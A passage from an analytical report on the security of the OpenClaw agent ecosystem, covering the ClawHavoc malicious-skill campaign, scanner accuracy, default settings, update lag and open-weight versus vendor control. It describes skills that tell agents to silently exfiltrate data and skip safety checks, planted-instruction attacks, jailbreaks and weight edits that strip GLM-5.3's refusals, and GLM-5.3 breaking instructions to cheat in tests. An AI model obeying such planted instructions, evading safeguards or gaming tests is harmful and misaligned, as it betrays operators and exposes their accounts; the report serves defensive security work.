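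Plugins require even more trust. OpenClaw's maintainers treat them as trusted code because they run inside the harness, where they can read messages and passwords and tamper with the checks meant to restrain the model. A sandbox around the agent's tools does not contain plugins. Without a sandbox, scripts in a skill are only a little safer, because they run with the agent's full system permissions (*SoK*, 2026).

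### ClawHavoc and the Cisco test

The first malicious skill appeared on ClawHub on 27 January 2026, according to *ClawHavoc*, a report by Antiy CERT, a Chinese security company's response team. On 31 January, seven accounts uploaded 386 more.

Koi (2026), another security company, made the campaign public the next day. Koi researcher Oren Yomtov used his own OpenClaw agent to help audit all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub, and checked every finding himself. He found 341 malicious skills, 335 of which seemed to come from a single campaign that Koi named ClawHavoc.

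A typical malicious skill came with professional-looking documentation and a list of prerequisites, including a "helper" program that was malware. On a Mac, it stole saved passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. The Windows version came in a password-protected archive, which antivirus software cannot scan. The attackers needed only a person, or an agent with permission to run commands, to follow the setup steps.

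Koi counted 111 fake cryptocurrency tools, 57 YouTube utilities, 28 updaters and 29 skills with names similar to that of ClawHub's command-line tool. Six skills came from outside the main campaign. Two of them hid a back door inside working code, and one was presented as a weather tool but sent out the file containing the agent's access keys.

Each attempt took the attackers almost no effort. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) notes that a publisher needed only an instruction file and an account more than a week old. One account uploaded 677 malicious packages.

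At around the same time, three Cisco researchers, Chang, Narajala and Habler, tested a different skill, "What Would Elon Do?", which someone had pushed to first place in the registry by inflating its popularity. Their scanner reported nine problems, two of them critical. The skill instructed the agent to send data silently to a server controlled by the skill's author, and to bypass its safety guidelines so that it would not ask first. One skill is too little evidence for the researchers' conclusion that OpenClaw "fails decisively", and their post also announces Cisco's own scanner. But the case does show that a high ranking is little evidence that a skill is safe.

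### Why the counts differ

Published rates of malicious skills range from under 0.2% to 36.8%. The highest is the rate *SoK* gives for early ClawHub. The lowest comes from *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026), a study of two other registries. Yang and colleagues report that the study confirmed 157 malicious skills.

| Source | What it counted | Malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Koi, 1 February | Skills then on ClawHub | 341 of 2,857 (12%) |
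| Antiy CERT, 5 February | Every package in ClawHub's history, including removed ones | 1,184 |
| Koi, 16 February | Running total as ClawHub grew | 824, with over 10,700 skills listed |
| Koc and colleagues, 31 May | ClawHub's automated verdicts on the latest versions | 206 of 67,453 (0.3%) |
| *Do Not Mention This to the User*, January | Skills on two other registries | 157 of 98,380 (0.16%) |

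The early February figures differ mainly because attackers seem to have kept uploading malicious skills. Antiy's timeline lists only about 390 up to 31 January, so most of its 1,184 packages probably appeared after Koi's audit. By the end of May, the registry was over twenty times larger than at Koi's first audit, and ClawHub had been blocking malware for months. *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (Pogorelec, 2026) gave another total in November.

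Copies inflate the counts too. *MalSkillBench* (2026) contains 703 malicious skills from ClawHub. Yang and colleagues removed the duplicates, which left 193, and judged 148 of those clearly malicious. They confirmed only 95 of the 157 skills from the other registries. ClawHavoc was therefore a few attacks repeated many times, which are easier to clean up than hundreds of separate ones.

Some widely quoted figures count security flaws, which a careless author can introduce by accident, rather than malware. Chang and colleagues cite research that found at least one vulnerability in 26% of 31,000 skills. TechInformed reports that the security company Snyk found 283 of 3,984 ClawHub skills exposing credentials.

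### Knowing the publisher

ClawHub's requirement that publishers have a week-old account did very little to stop malicious packages. Antiy traced the 1,184 it found to twelve accounts, and nothing distinguished those accounts from honest newcomers in advance. Checking publishers' real identities would make bans harder to evade but would also deter contributors who prefer a pseudonym.

In June 2026, Manifold Security found 23 ClawHub listings whose names made them look official, according to DoNews' *ClawHub插件市场现23个冒名官方技能*, a machine-written news brief. *Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks* (Underhill, 2026) treats the case as a warning about the whole supply chain. Manifold had no evidence of malicious code in the listings, and ClawHub tightened its naming rules and removed them all within two days.

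Even a verified publisher can lose control of an account. ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) describes attackers who used a stolen access token to push malware into 20 real developers' repositories. Honest authors also make mistakes. Koc and colleagues found that a known OpenClaw maintainer's skill for controlling Roku devices could also take commands over Telegram. The skill did not make this clear or properly restrict who could send the commands.

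### Scanning

In February, OpenClaw announced that it would scan every skill with VirusTotal, a service that combines the results of many antivirus engines. A language model also reads the whole package and summarises what it does. ClawHub approves skills judged benign, puts a warning on suspicious ones and blocks malicious ones. It rescans every skill daily. OpenClaw said the scanning was "not a silver bullet", since a harmful instruction in plain language won't match any virus signature.

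Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, found five malicious skills that ClawHub had failed to block between February and May. Two used the same kind of fake prerequisite as ClawHavoc, months after Koi had described it. Another contained 22 MB of padding, because many scanners skip very large files. The other two used no conventional malware. One gave financial advice that steered people to its author's affiliate links, and the other had agents pool cryptocurrency in a scheme that let its operator buy a new token first. ClawHub deleted all five after Unit 42 reported them.

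By 1 June, OpenClaw had added SkillSpector, an NVIDIA scanner that looks for hidden instructions and for mismatches between a skill's stated and actual behavior. ClawScan, a reviewing agent built on OpenAI's Codex, weighs SkillSpector's findings with those from VirusTotal and ClawHub's own pattern checks, then gives a verdict before the skill goes public.

The three scanners mostly flag different skills. Koc and colleagues found that 81.9% of flagged skills were flagged by only one scanner. They think this is because each scanner inspects something different, and their data fit that explanation. VirusTotal flagged 73% of the skills that ClawScan labeled malicious, while SkillSpector flagged 7%. For skills that ClawScan labeled suspicious, the figures were 13% and 75%. But the verdicts came from a model, so the study can't show how often any scanner was right.

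Xiong and Zhang compared the scanners with two human reviewers, who labelled 180 skills from a pool of 276 and flagged any that deserved a closer look. The model-based scanner on ClawHub caught 61% of the flagged skills, VirusTotal 25% and the pattern checks 22%. The reviewers flagged much more than malware, so these rates make the scanners look worse than they are.

Yang and colleagues tested how well six scanners detect malware specifically, using 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills. Researchers had written most of these skills as test cases. The table shows five of the scanners, each with the language model that gave its best overall result. ClawHub's own pattern checks use no model.

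| Scanner | Malicious skills missed | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| skill-vetter (no registry uses it) | 7.0% | 6.3% |
| Cisco's skill-scanner | 4.9% | 17.8% |
| NVIDIA's SkillSpector | 5.8% | 22.2% |
| Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard | 13.9% | 8.5% |
| ClawHub's pattern checks | 92.6% | 0% |

Many of the false alarms occurred because scanners judged an action without considering its purpose. One scanner flagged a skill that makes phone calls for its user because the skill sent its access key to the company that had issued the key, which is how the skill logs in. Scanners also dismissed real threats after finding them, as Tencent's scanner did in 324 of its 412 misses. Errors like these look fixable, and better instructions to skill-vetter's model improved its results in eight of nine settings.

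### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate scanner produces mostly false alarms when malware is rare. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a registry holds 10,000 skills, of which 200 are malicious. Its scanner catches 95% of the malicious skills and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

- It catches 190 malicious skills and misses 10.
- It also flags 490 of the 9,800 harmless ones.
- That makes 680 flagged skills, of which 490, or 72%, are harmless.

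At the error rates Yang and colleagues measured, Cisco's scanner would flag about 1,740 harmless skills in the same registry and catch 190 malicious ones. The proportion of malware matters just as much. If only 0.3% of the skills were malicious, as in ClawScan's verdicts, the scanner in the earlier example would flag about 500 harmless skills and catch 28 or 29 malicious ones.

OpenClaw reports that its team closed more than 700 ClawHub moderation issues in a single month. Around 460 were appeals from authors whose skills the scanner had wrongly marked as suspicious. Nobody can work out the scanner's error rate from these figures, because the 460 includes only authors who noticed a flag and appealed, and the 700 leaves out every flag that nobody contested. The appeals make up about two thirds of the issues, but this share is not comparable to the 72% in the example, which is the proportion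 of flags that are wrong.

The appeals do show why ClawHub only warns about suspicious skills. Blocking them would have removed 25,504 skills at the end of May, or 37.8% of the registry. But people soon learn to ignore a warning that appears on more than a third of listings.

### Human moderation

Human reviewers can judge a skill's purpose, but there are far too few of them. Of the listings visible in June, 26,229 dated from March alone. Reviewing those at ten minutes each would have taken about 4,400 hours, or a month of full-time work for 27 people.

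ClawHub also relies on its users. After ClawHavoc, it added a report button, and it automatically hides any skill that three different people report. This works only once people have noticed something wrong, and three rivals could use it to hide a good skill. Perhaps few people are looking, too, since Xiong and Zhang found that 78% of listings had neither a star nor a comment.

Outside researchers have also lost some access. A public archive of ClawHub's skill files went offline between March and June, and the text of users' comments disappeared from the site. OpenClaw partly made up for this by publishing the scan results and cleaned-up contents of 67,453 skills.

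### Signatures, permissions and pinned versions

A digital signature proves that a package came from the holder of a particular key and that nobody has altered it since. Koc and colleagues describe signing on ClawHub as proposed but not yet implemented. For now, each skill has a Skill Card, on which the registry records who published it, where it came from and what ClawScan found.

Signing would stop someone from swapping a skill's files on their way to the operator, but it would not have stopped ClawHavoc, because the attackers could have signed their own malware. The attackers in ThreatRoundup's report used a genuine, validly signed updater for the text editor Notepad++ to load a malicious file they had placed beside it. In late November, one of their skills was still on another registry, skills.sh, and had passed three security audits.

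Operators could see what a skill needs before installing it if its author declared the permissions. OpenClaw, for example, checks that authors declare any access keys their skills use. But few authors declare much. Xiong and Zhang found nearly 154,000 signs of powerful access, of which only 450 came from formal declarations and the rest from the wording of the skills.

A declaration also has no effect unless the harness enforces it. *ClawdPwned*, a study of malicious OpenClaw skills, proposes permission manifests and a confirmation step for individual actions. Enforcement would have prevented the fake weather tool from opening the file of access keys. A malicious invoice skill would be harder to stop, because handling invoices is a legitimate reason for access to the operator's mail.

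Pinning a skill means staying on one version until the operator chooses to update. This protects against authors who turn malicious later. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that attackers cloned skills and later added code to steal credentials, and that one family of these skills was downloaded 1.7 million times. ClawHub's daily scans address the same danger.

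Pinning a skill to one version freezes only the files in its package. Unit 42 found a financial-advice skill that downloaded its list of products every time it ran, so its author could change the links without publishing a new version. Pinning also delays fixes to legitimate skills.

### Cleaning up infected machines

Removing a skill from the registry does not remove copies that people have already installed. When Antiy published its report, 60 malicious packages were still available after the first clean-up, and people had downloaded them 14,285 times. Koi released a free tool that checks installed skills against its list of known malware. The tool is a skill on ClawHub, and Koi later found fake security scanners among the malware there, so operators have to be careful to install the real one.

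Deleting the skill may not be enough. Unit 42 describes fake updaters that set up a scheduled task, which kept the attacker's connection alive after the skill was deleted. Attackers can also still use passwords they have already stolen, and Antiy tells affected users to change every password and token they had connected to OpenClaw.

Open code also makes copies hard to remove. In ThreatRoundup's case, the original account was gone, but 487 public repositories, 413 of them forks, still contained the malicious files in late November.

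### Would a closed store do better?

Companies such as Apple and Google review software before listing it in their app stores. Antiy, which has helped most Chinese phone brands design such checks, says the usual methods include automated analysis, manual spot checks and a system for handling complaints. It describes the result as a prolonged battle with attackers.

Extension stores have a poor record. Koc and colleagues cite a study of more than 90,000 skills for Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, which found that vetting was weak and that developers could change a skill's behaviour on their own servers after approval. They also cite research on browser extensions, which found that many rule-breaking extensions resembled ones the stores had already vetted and stayed available after they were discovered. Review clearly lets malware through, but that doesn't make it useless.

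The main benefit of human review before publication is that it makes each attempt to publish a malicious extension harder. One account could hardly have got 677 packages past human reviewers in a few days. But honest contributors also have to wait, and reviewers sometimes wrongly reject their work. On ClawHub, about 460 authors appealed in one month, and their skills only carried a warning. A closed store might have kept those skills out until someone answered the appeals.

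Even if OpenClaw closed its store, operators could still install skills from any Git repository or from other registries. One of these registries, SkillsMP, indexes over four million skill files and has no scanner, according to Yang and colleagues.

A reviewed section inside an open registry looks more practical. Xiong and Zhang found that the most popular 1% of listings, about 650 skills, accounted for 21% of downloads. If each took an hour to review, four people could check them all by hand in about a month. They would also have to check new versions, and the section would cover only a small part of what people install. Attackers could inflate their download counts to get into the section, but that would put their skills in front of a reviewer. Strangers could still publish freely in the rest of ClawHub, and operators with sensitive accounts could avoid the unreviewed skills.

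## Getting safe settings and repairs to the people who run agents

A reviewed section of ClawHub would protect only the operators who used only that section. The project's other protections also depend on operators, who have to turn on the sandbox and install the fixes themselves.

### What OpenClaw 2.0 turned on

Many people never change a program's settings, so whoever sets the defaults chooses for them. Cohen said in February that most operators never turned on OpenClaw's sandbox. Version 2.0 was a good opportunity to turn it on by default, because the developers were rebuilding the installation anyway.

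They did not take it. The table draws mainly on OpenClaw's security notes for the release, *v2026.8.1*. Its first and last rows come from *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* (Pogorelec, 2026).

| Protection | Default in version 2.0 | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Login for a gateway that other machines can reach | Setup stops if there is none | Gateways that operators set up earlier |
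| Review of what a plugin asks to do | On for plugins from outside the project | Plugins already enabled keep their access |
| Warning labels on text from the web | On | The model can still obey the text |
| Removal of passwords from logs | On for common formats | Formats the filter does not recognise |
| Sandbox | Off | Commands run directly on the operator's machine |
| Automatic updates | Off | Fixes wait for the operator |
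| Encryption of stored secrets | None | Anyone who can read OpenClaw's folder can read them |
| Encryption of the conversation snapshot in the browser | None | Anyone who can read the browser profile can read it |

The protections that were turned on cause the operator very little trouble. The sandbox and automatic updates, which can both break something that worked before, stayed off.

Brandon Vigliarolo, reviewing the release for the technology news site The Register, wrote that it made OpenClaw easier to install but was "not bringing security by default along with that accessibility". He criticised the missing sandbox and the unencrypted secrets. The missing sandbox is the more serious problem. An agent that runs unattended has to unlock its own passwords, so the key is usually stored on the same machine, where malware could probably steal it too. Encryption would mainly help if someone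 stole the disk or a backup. A sandbox could stop a manipulated agent from reaching the file that holds the secrets.

Version 2.0 can use a password without showing it to the model. The harness inserts the password into a web request while the request is on its way to an approved address. This does not cover commands that run inside containers, so an operator who sandboxes a command this way has to protect its password by other means.

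In the launch post, OpenClaw's developers say they wanted to make installation easier first. People now reach a first conversation sooner and finish setting up by talking to the agent. OpenClaw presents the result as software that people can own and shape around their lives. But new users now have a working agent before they have decided what it should be able to access, and they have little reason to go back and decide. There is still a decent case for the quicker setup, since few newcomers would read a page of security questions and fewer would understand it.

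OpenClaw's *Security*, a documentation page from October, describes the defaults as "conservative". Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority calls them "permissive" in *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026). Both descriptions are fair. The defaults are conservative about who can reach the agent, since the gateway accepts connections only from its own machine and most chat connections require pairing. They are permissive about what the agent can do once it is working, which is what the fake invoice exploits. For instance, the agent can run commands as the operator, and if it has the messaging tool, it can write to people in other conversations and on other chat services.

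New defaults also do little for people who already run the software. Version 2.0 lets an operator give each session read-only, guarded, workspace or full access, but sessions created before the upgrade keep the old global setting.

The defaults do not seem to have changed much since. When Parvez Mohammed tested version 2026.9.3 on a Mac mini, sandboxing was off and the agent could read, change and delete files outside its workspace, according to ClawBeat's *I Tested OpenClaw’s Security Boundaries* (2026). Releasebot's *OpenClaw Release Notes* (2026) lists no new configuration options for version 2026.11.3, released on 10 November, but it does list a fix that keeps image previews inside the permitted folders when a session requires a sandbox.

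### Counting exposed agents

Security companies scan the internet for machines that respond the way an OpenClaw gateway does. A gateway that responds is reachable, but it may still require a login. If it doesn't, anyone who finds it can give the agent orders. A reachable gateway is vulnerable if it runs a version with a known flaw that an outsider can exploit. A gateway can be reachable, lack a login or be vulnerable without anyone having broken in.

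Published totals mix these groups up. rekt.news reported hundreds of installations with no login around the time of the January name change. Fort's February post cited over 42,000 open to the public internet, and HackerNoob.tips gives more than 40,000 for early 2026. These figures are compatible, because most of the reachable gateways may well have required a login.

The largest figure, 245,000, comes from an OpenClaw News headline from around late May about four flaws that the security company Cyera had found. "Exposed" in that headline could mean reachable, or reachable and running a flawed version. An AI assistant writes the site's posts, and one also wrote the HackerNoob.tips article. The figure is the most recent of the four figures but a weak one, so comparing it with February's 42,000 doesn't establish that exposure grew sixfold. Scan counts also differ for reasons unrelated to security.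 For example, a scan that runs for weeks can count the same home connection several times as its address changes.

On an ordinary installation the gateway is not reachable from outside, so if one is exposed, somebody has usually changed a setting. Container images are an exception because they accept outside connections by default, and the OpenClaw documentation tells operators to require a login for them. Someone who chose a container because it sounded safer could therefore end up more exposed than someone with an ordinary installation.

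The new setup check should reduce the number of gateways with no login, the most dangerous group, but it doesn't protect against attacks that arrive by email.

### How long a fix takes to arrive

OpenClaw checks for a new version once a day by default but does not install it. An operator has to turn automatic updates on.

The following example uses invented numbers. A thousand people run agents with the same flaw. The maintainers publish a fix on day 0, and by day 2 an attacker has worked out an exploit from it. Half of the operators have updated by day 14. Suppose that half of the remainder update in each fortnight after that, so that the share still vulnerable on day t is

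2^(−t/14)

When the exploit appears, 906 of the thousand agents are still vulnerable. On day 28 there are 250, and on day 42 there are 125. The slower half are each exposed for at least 12 days and average 32, while the faster half average just over four. The slower half therefore account for 88% of the total days of exposure.

Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

| Situation | Average days exposed | Still vulnerable on day 14 |
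|---|---|---|
| Everyone updates by hand | 18.3 | 500 |
| Everyone updates automatically within a day | 0 | 0 |
| Only the faster half turn on automatic updates | 16.1 | 500 |
| A support release gets the fix 5 days late, but its users then update twice as fast | 13.1 | 410 |
| A fork gets the fix 21 days late | 39.2 | 1,000 |

The third row is the problem for OpenClaw. People who look for an automatic-update setting would probably have updated promptly anyway, so offering the setting helps much less than turning it on for everyone.

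A support release is an older version that receives fixes but no new features. It can get fixes to users sooner than the main version, even when it releases them later, if people are less reluctant to install smaller updates. A fork has this advantage only if its developers quickly adopt fixes from the original. If they take three weeks to do so, even diligent users have no fix to install in the meantime.

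OpenClaw could replace these guesses with data on how quickly a release spreads, because its daily update check includes the version each installation is running. The data would cover only operators who leave the check on. The more detailed feature statistics are opt-in and do not measure active users.

A record in GCVE (2026) describes a flaw that let someone who logged in through a trusted proxy claim administrator powers. The fix was in version 2026.3.31, whose number suggests a release on 31 March. Operators would then have had four weeks to update before the record was published on 28 April. At the pace in the example, a quarter of them would still have been vulnerable by then. CISA's assessment the next day recorded no exploitation.

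### When the update is the problem

Operators who put off updates may have good reason to. In the 230 days before the long gap that preceded version 2.0, the developers shipped 106 releases, about one every two days, and some of them were bad.

The trouble began around version 2026.4.24 and was obvious by 2026.4.29. Gateways slowed down, some installations got stuck in a loop while repairing plugins, and connections to Discord, Telegram and WhatsApp worked poorly. Steinberger apologised on the OpenClaw website. The problems came partly from a security improvement that was half finished for several releases. He had been moving features out of the core so that operators would install fewer packages written by strangers. He also wrote that too much of the release, review and support work depended on him.

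Some people reasonably went back to an earlier version when their assistant broke. But 2026.4.24 also contained the fix for one of the flaws that became public on 28 May. Anyone who returned to 2026.4.23 lost that fix and had about a month to find a later release that worked before the flaw became public. Automatic updates would not have helped, because they would have delivered the faulty releases to more people, sooner. In an example from the documentation, the updater waits six hours and then spreads installations over the next twelve, which gives the maintainers less than a day to notice a fault and withdraw the release.

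OpenClaw's maintainers now usually release stable builds as a beta first, according to *Release channels*, though they can still publish directly. The project also introduced an extended-stable line, which *On the Road to LTS* describes as a step towards long-term support. A new line starts each month, and maintainers copy security and reliability fixes into it from later versions. The first, 2026.6.33, was based on 2026.6.11.

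This suits a cautious operator better than a release every two days, but the maintainers promise to support a line only until the next one starts, with a minimum of one month. On 10 November they published 2026.9.37 from a line they had already retired. Among other things, it stopped agents from automatically attaching photos and screenshots from paired devices to their replies. The exception was sensible, and it suggests that a month is too short for some operators who chose the line for its stability.

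The other weakness is that extended-stable never updates automatically. OpenClaw can notify the operator of a new version, but the operator has to install it. These small, conservative updates would be the safest to automate.

Returning to an older release has also become harder. Version 2.0 moved conversations into a database, and Pogorelec warns that anyone who goes back must first restore archived transcripts and will not see newer sessions in the older release. The advice to make a verified backup before upgrading is sound, but the extra step may lead people to delay an update that closes security holes.

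### Help for operators

OpenClaw includes a command that audits an installation's settings, rates the severity of each problem, and can fix some of them automatically. The documentation gives an order for dealing with the findings. The maintainers' general rule of "identity first" is a good guide, meaning that operators should block strangers from using the agent before they work on tool permissions.

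In Mohammed's test, the audit flagged a small model with web access and no sandbox as a critical problem, and warned about browser control and tools with elevated privileges. Those are the right things to flag, but the agent keeps all of that access until someone acts on the warnings. The audit also helps only people who know to run it, so the setup for newcomers would be an obvious place to run it automatically.

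A separate guide has a checklist to complete before exposing the gateway beyond its own machine, and steps for undoing the change. Another page explains how to contain the agent, replace its passwords and collect evidence after a suspected break-in.

Singapore's case study, published on 14 May 2026, is the most thorough outside advice. IMDA drew on the experience of two government agencies and of companies including Grab, Microsoft and Tencent. Its recommendations include these:

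- Keep OpenClaw away from critical systems. For individuals, that includes financial transactions and sensitive personal data.
- Run it on a dedicated device or a separate cloud machine, without administrator rights. A basic container may not be enough.
- Use several agents with narrow jobs, each with its own accounts.
- Require a person's approval for payments, deletion of critical data and messages sent on an organisation's behalf, and enforce this outside the prompt.
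- Put the off switch, the network rules and the logs where the agent cannot change them.
- Keep real passwords out of the agent and have a proxy add them to approved requests.
- Save the logs somewhere permanent, because the default folder empties when the computer restarts.
- After a break-in, rebuild the machine from a clean copy.

IMDA also tells operators to test the controls by trying to break them. An operator might ask the agent to open a file it should not be able to read, or ask it to "clean up the folder" and check that it shows a preview and waits for approval before deleting anything. These tests catch failures that checking the settings would miss, such as a network rule that looks correct but has no effect.

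A company with an IT department could do all of this. A parent who wants messages about homework will not set up a proxy, but could run the agent on an old laptop, give it its own email account and forward the school's emails there. IMDA's advice about sensitive data is harder to follow, since it rules out much of what people want a personal assistant for. IMDA acknowledges this trade-off between usefulness and safety, and asks that the risk people take be a deliberate choice, "not the result of default configurations that were overlooked".

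Another way to help operators is to give them a hardened distribution, a version of the software that someone else has packaged with stricter settings already in place. IMDA gives NVIDIA's NemoClaw as an example. Operators stay protected unless they loosen the restrictions.

However, users then also depend on the packager for fixes. If it copies OpenClaw's code and releases fixes three weeks late, its users fall into the last row of the table above. NemoClaw's lower completion rates in the tests by Li and colleagues suggest that stricter settings also get in the way of ordinary work. A buyer should ask how soon the packager passes on OpenClaw's security fixes and which settings it has changed.

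### Software for everyone

In January 2026 an OpenClaw maintainer known as Shadow warned on Discord that anyone who could not understand how to run a command line would find this "far too dangerous of a project for you to use safely". In his introduction to the OpenClaw Foundation, Steinberger describes its mission as "to bring personal AI to everyone", but most people cannot use a command line.

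Shadow's test is crude, because a programmer who uses the command line every day can still approve every prompt without reading it, and a careful person who has never opened a terminal might run a narrow agent for years without trouble. But the difficult installation kept some people out, and those who completed it had at least shown that they could follow instructions and edit a settings file, so they had a fair chance of being able to turn on a sandbox. Version 2.0 is much easier to install but still doesn't turn on the sandbox automatically, so more of the people who most need safe defaults can now install it without getting them.

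More documentation will not close that gap. The researcher Shea-Blymyer told Fortune (2026) in February that OpenClaw's security pages are meant to keep users alert, but that most average users are unlikely to fully understand the problems. He also said that access makes these agents both more interesting and more dangerous, which is why users tend to disregard warnings to grant less of it.

If the Foundation means "everyone", the defaults for new installations should assume an operator who will never change them. Automatic updates would be on, preferably from the extended-stable line, because a newcomer may not know the setting exists and experienced operators could quickly turn it off.

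The sandbox is harder to turn on for everyone because it depends on other software that a newcomer may not have, and a sandbox that fails to start would make a poor first impression. Setup could instead start from the agent's job and grant only the access it needs. The homework agent needs to read one inbox and write to one Telegram chat, so it could start with those two permissions and no tool for running commands. The first time the operator asked for something more, the request would be refused, and the operator would have to decide whether the new task was worth the extra access.

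## Whether central control by a company makes agents safer

A company that runs its own agent can change the service for every customer at once, without persuading anyone to install a fix or turn on a sandbox. But it can only act on problems it has noticed, and several of its controls protect other people from its customers more than they protect the customers.

### Who can do what in each arrangement

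An operator has roughly three choices. They can use a vendor-run agent, where one company supplies the harness, the model and the servers. They can use an open harness that calls a company's model over the internet, as when OpenClaw runs on Claude. Or they can pair an open harness with an open-weight model and run both on hardware they control.

| Power | Vendor-run agent | Open harness, company's model | Open harness, downloaded model |
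|---|---|---|---|
| Screen requests | The company | The company, for whatever the harness sends to the model | Only the operator |
| See misuse in logs | The company | The company, for the same text | Only the operator |
| Close an account | The company | The company, but the operator can take the harness to another provider | Nobody, as there is no account |
| Force an update | The company, for harness and model | The company, for the model only | Nobody |
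| Cut off service | The company | The company, for its own model only | Nobody |

In the middle arrangement, the model company receives the text of the plumber's email as part of the prompt. The company could scan it for planted instructions and improve the scan for every customer overnight. But it can't turn on the operator's sandbox or stop a command that the harness has already started.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run the model themselves. The Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August 2026. According to the reporters Baptista and Chen, Z.ai had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. The screening and monitoring systems are separate from the model, so they protect only the service that runs them. A downloaded copy includes only the training, and its new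 owner can train it further. Supporters of open weights accept this. NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter that Microsoft, Meta and others also signed, says that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control".

In practice, hosting companies can exercise some of the control that a vendor gives up by releasing a model's weights. Vonk (2026) points out in *Open weights, no brakes* that GLM-5.3 needs data-centre hardware, so many operators will use it through a host. A host can screen requests, keep logs and close accounts much as a vendor can. But someone banned by one host can go to another, or rent servers and run the model unobserved.

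### Two risks that need different powers

Arguments about open weights often conflate two kinds of operator. A malicious operator wants an agent that will break into other people's systems. An honest operator wants invoices filed, but the agent obeys an instruction in an email or deletes the wrong folder.

Refusals, logs and account closures mainly target malicious operators. They do very little for a parent with a homework agent, who never asks for anything a model would refuse. That parent needs timely updates, safe defaults and a model that is good at ignoring planted instructions. Screening helps against both malicious operators and planted instructions if the company also checks incoming emails and web pages. The company can also cut off service to stop an attacker or halt an agent with a dangerous fault, but in the second case every honest operator loses the agent.

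The evidence is mixed on whether closed models resist planted instructions better than open-weight ones. In 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, found that agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as agents on leading American models to follow malicious instructions. In the tests by Li and colleagues, a newer DeepSeek model was also less resistant, at least in ZeroClaw. But in *Security Engineering of OpenClaw*, attacks worked slightly more often on GPT-5.2 than on two open-weight models.

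None of those open-weight models is small. An ordinary home computer can only run a much smaller one, and the very small model in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* was fooled almost every time an attacker had ten tries. The experiment did not test a leading closed model on the same prompts, so it doesn't measure the gap between the two. Still, size looks like a bigger worry than the licence. Operators who keep their mail at home for privacy may be giving it to a model that is much easier to fool.

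Li and colleagues did not consistently find that honest operators are better protected when one company makes both the harness and the model, though such a company should have the best chance of protecting them because it can fit each to the other. Attacks that planted instructions in the agent's memory or skills worked on OpenAI's Codex about as often as on OpenClaw, while Anthropic's Claude Code did about as well as ZeroClaw, an open harness. Sixty cases each is a small sample, but it should have been enough to show a large and general advantage for company control.

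Models can also break rules without an attacker. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the AI security company Irregular found GLM-5.3 violating instructions in some of its tests. This matters to an operator who tells an agent to leave certain files alone. However, closed models have done the same and worse despite their makers' control.

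### What Anthropic found in GLM-5.3

The most detailed case for central control concerns malicious operators. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an analysis Anthropic published on 29 September, found that GLM-5.3 was almost as good at building attacks as Claude Mythos Preview. Anyone can download GLM-5.3, whereas Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to selected organisations.

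The first three rows of the table give Anthropic's results, with the detailed figures from Vonk's account. The last two come from CAISI, which published its assessment twelve days earlier.

| Test | GLM-5.3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Complete attacks on known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 50 of 410 attempts | Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 |
| Full takeover of open-source programs, 100 tasks | 4% | Mythos Preview: 6%; Claude Opus 4.6: 0% |
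| Simple ways around the safeguards, in a simulated world | Worked 64% to 100% of the time | Did not succeed against safeguarded Claude models |
| CAISI's score on ExploitBench | 61.1% | Best US model: 100% |
| CAISI's score on ExploitGym | 9.4% | Best US model: 44.4% |

In the first row, the gap between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview is small enough that two equally good models would show one as large about half the time. CAISI's results look much worse for GLM-5.3, partly because CAISI took the best of three attempts and gave credit for partial success, while Anthropic counted only complete attacks. CAISI put the model about four months behind the best American ones. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute reported a similar lag for earlier open models. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched closed models released four to seven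 months before them, while the lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

Whichever figure is right, a company that keeps a model closed delays attackers by months at most. That delay can be very useful if defenders take advantage of it. Fasano and colleagues say that organisations with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

Anthropic's researchers also tried GLM-5.3 on real software. One researcher left it working on a copy of a popular browser for a day, spending less than an hour on the task themselves. According to Vonk, the model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a working attack. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maintainer. In another session, a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, built an attack from a known Chrome flaw for about $20 of computing at Z.ai's prices.

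GLM-5.3's refusals could also be bypassed. A plain false cover story got the model to comply in 64% of trials. Two other techniques worked 92% and 100% of the time, and both need access that Anthropic does not give its own customers. One of them alters the model's weights, which Anthropic did for about $4,400 and estimated an experienced team could do for about $1,200. Afterwards the model refused only 2% to 12% of clearly harmful requests, down from over 90%, and did no worse on science questions. Other people had put modified versions online within days of the model's release.

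Training a model to refuse harmful requests is weak protection once strangers have the weights. It may stop someone who asks casually, but not a criminal group with a small budget, and once one person publishes a copy with the refusals removed, everyone else can download it. An honest operator could also download such a copy by mistake and would have no easy way to tell what else its author had changed.

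Anthropic has a commercial interest here, since GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor. Vonk notes that Anthropic's analysis leaves out a precaution Z.ai took. After announcing the model on 14 August, Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks of safety testing and hardening. A researcher quoted by Baptista and Chen thought this was the first time a Chinese lab had publicly cited safety as a reason for such a delay. But Anthropic's commercial interest doesn't make its results wrong. A programmer who blogs as jyn had published a similar warning before Anthropic did, and agreed with Anthropic's warning while noting the company's financial motive.

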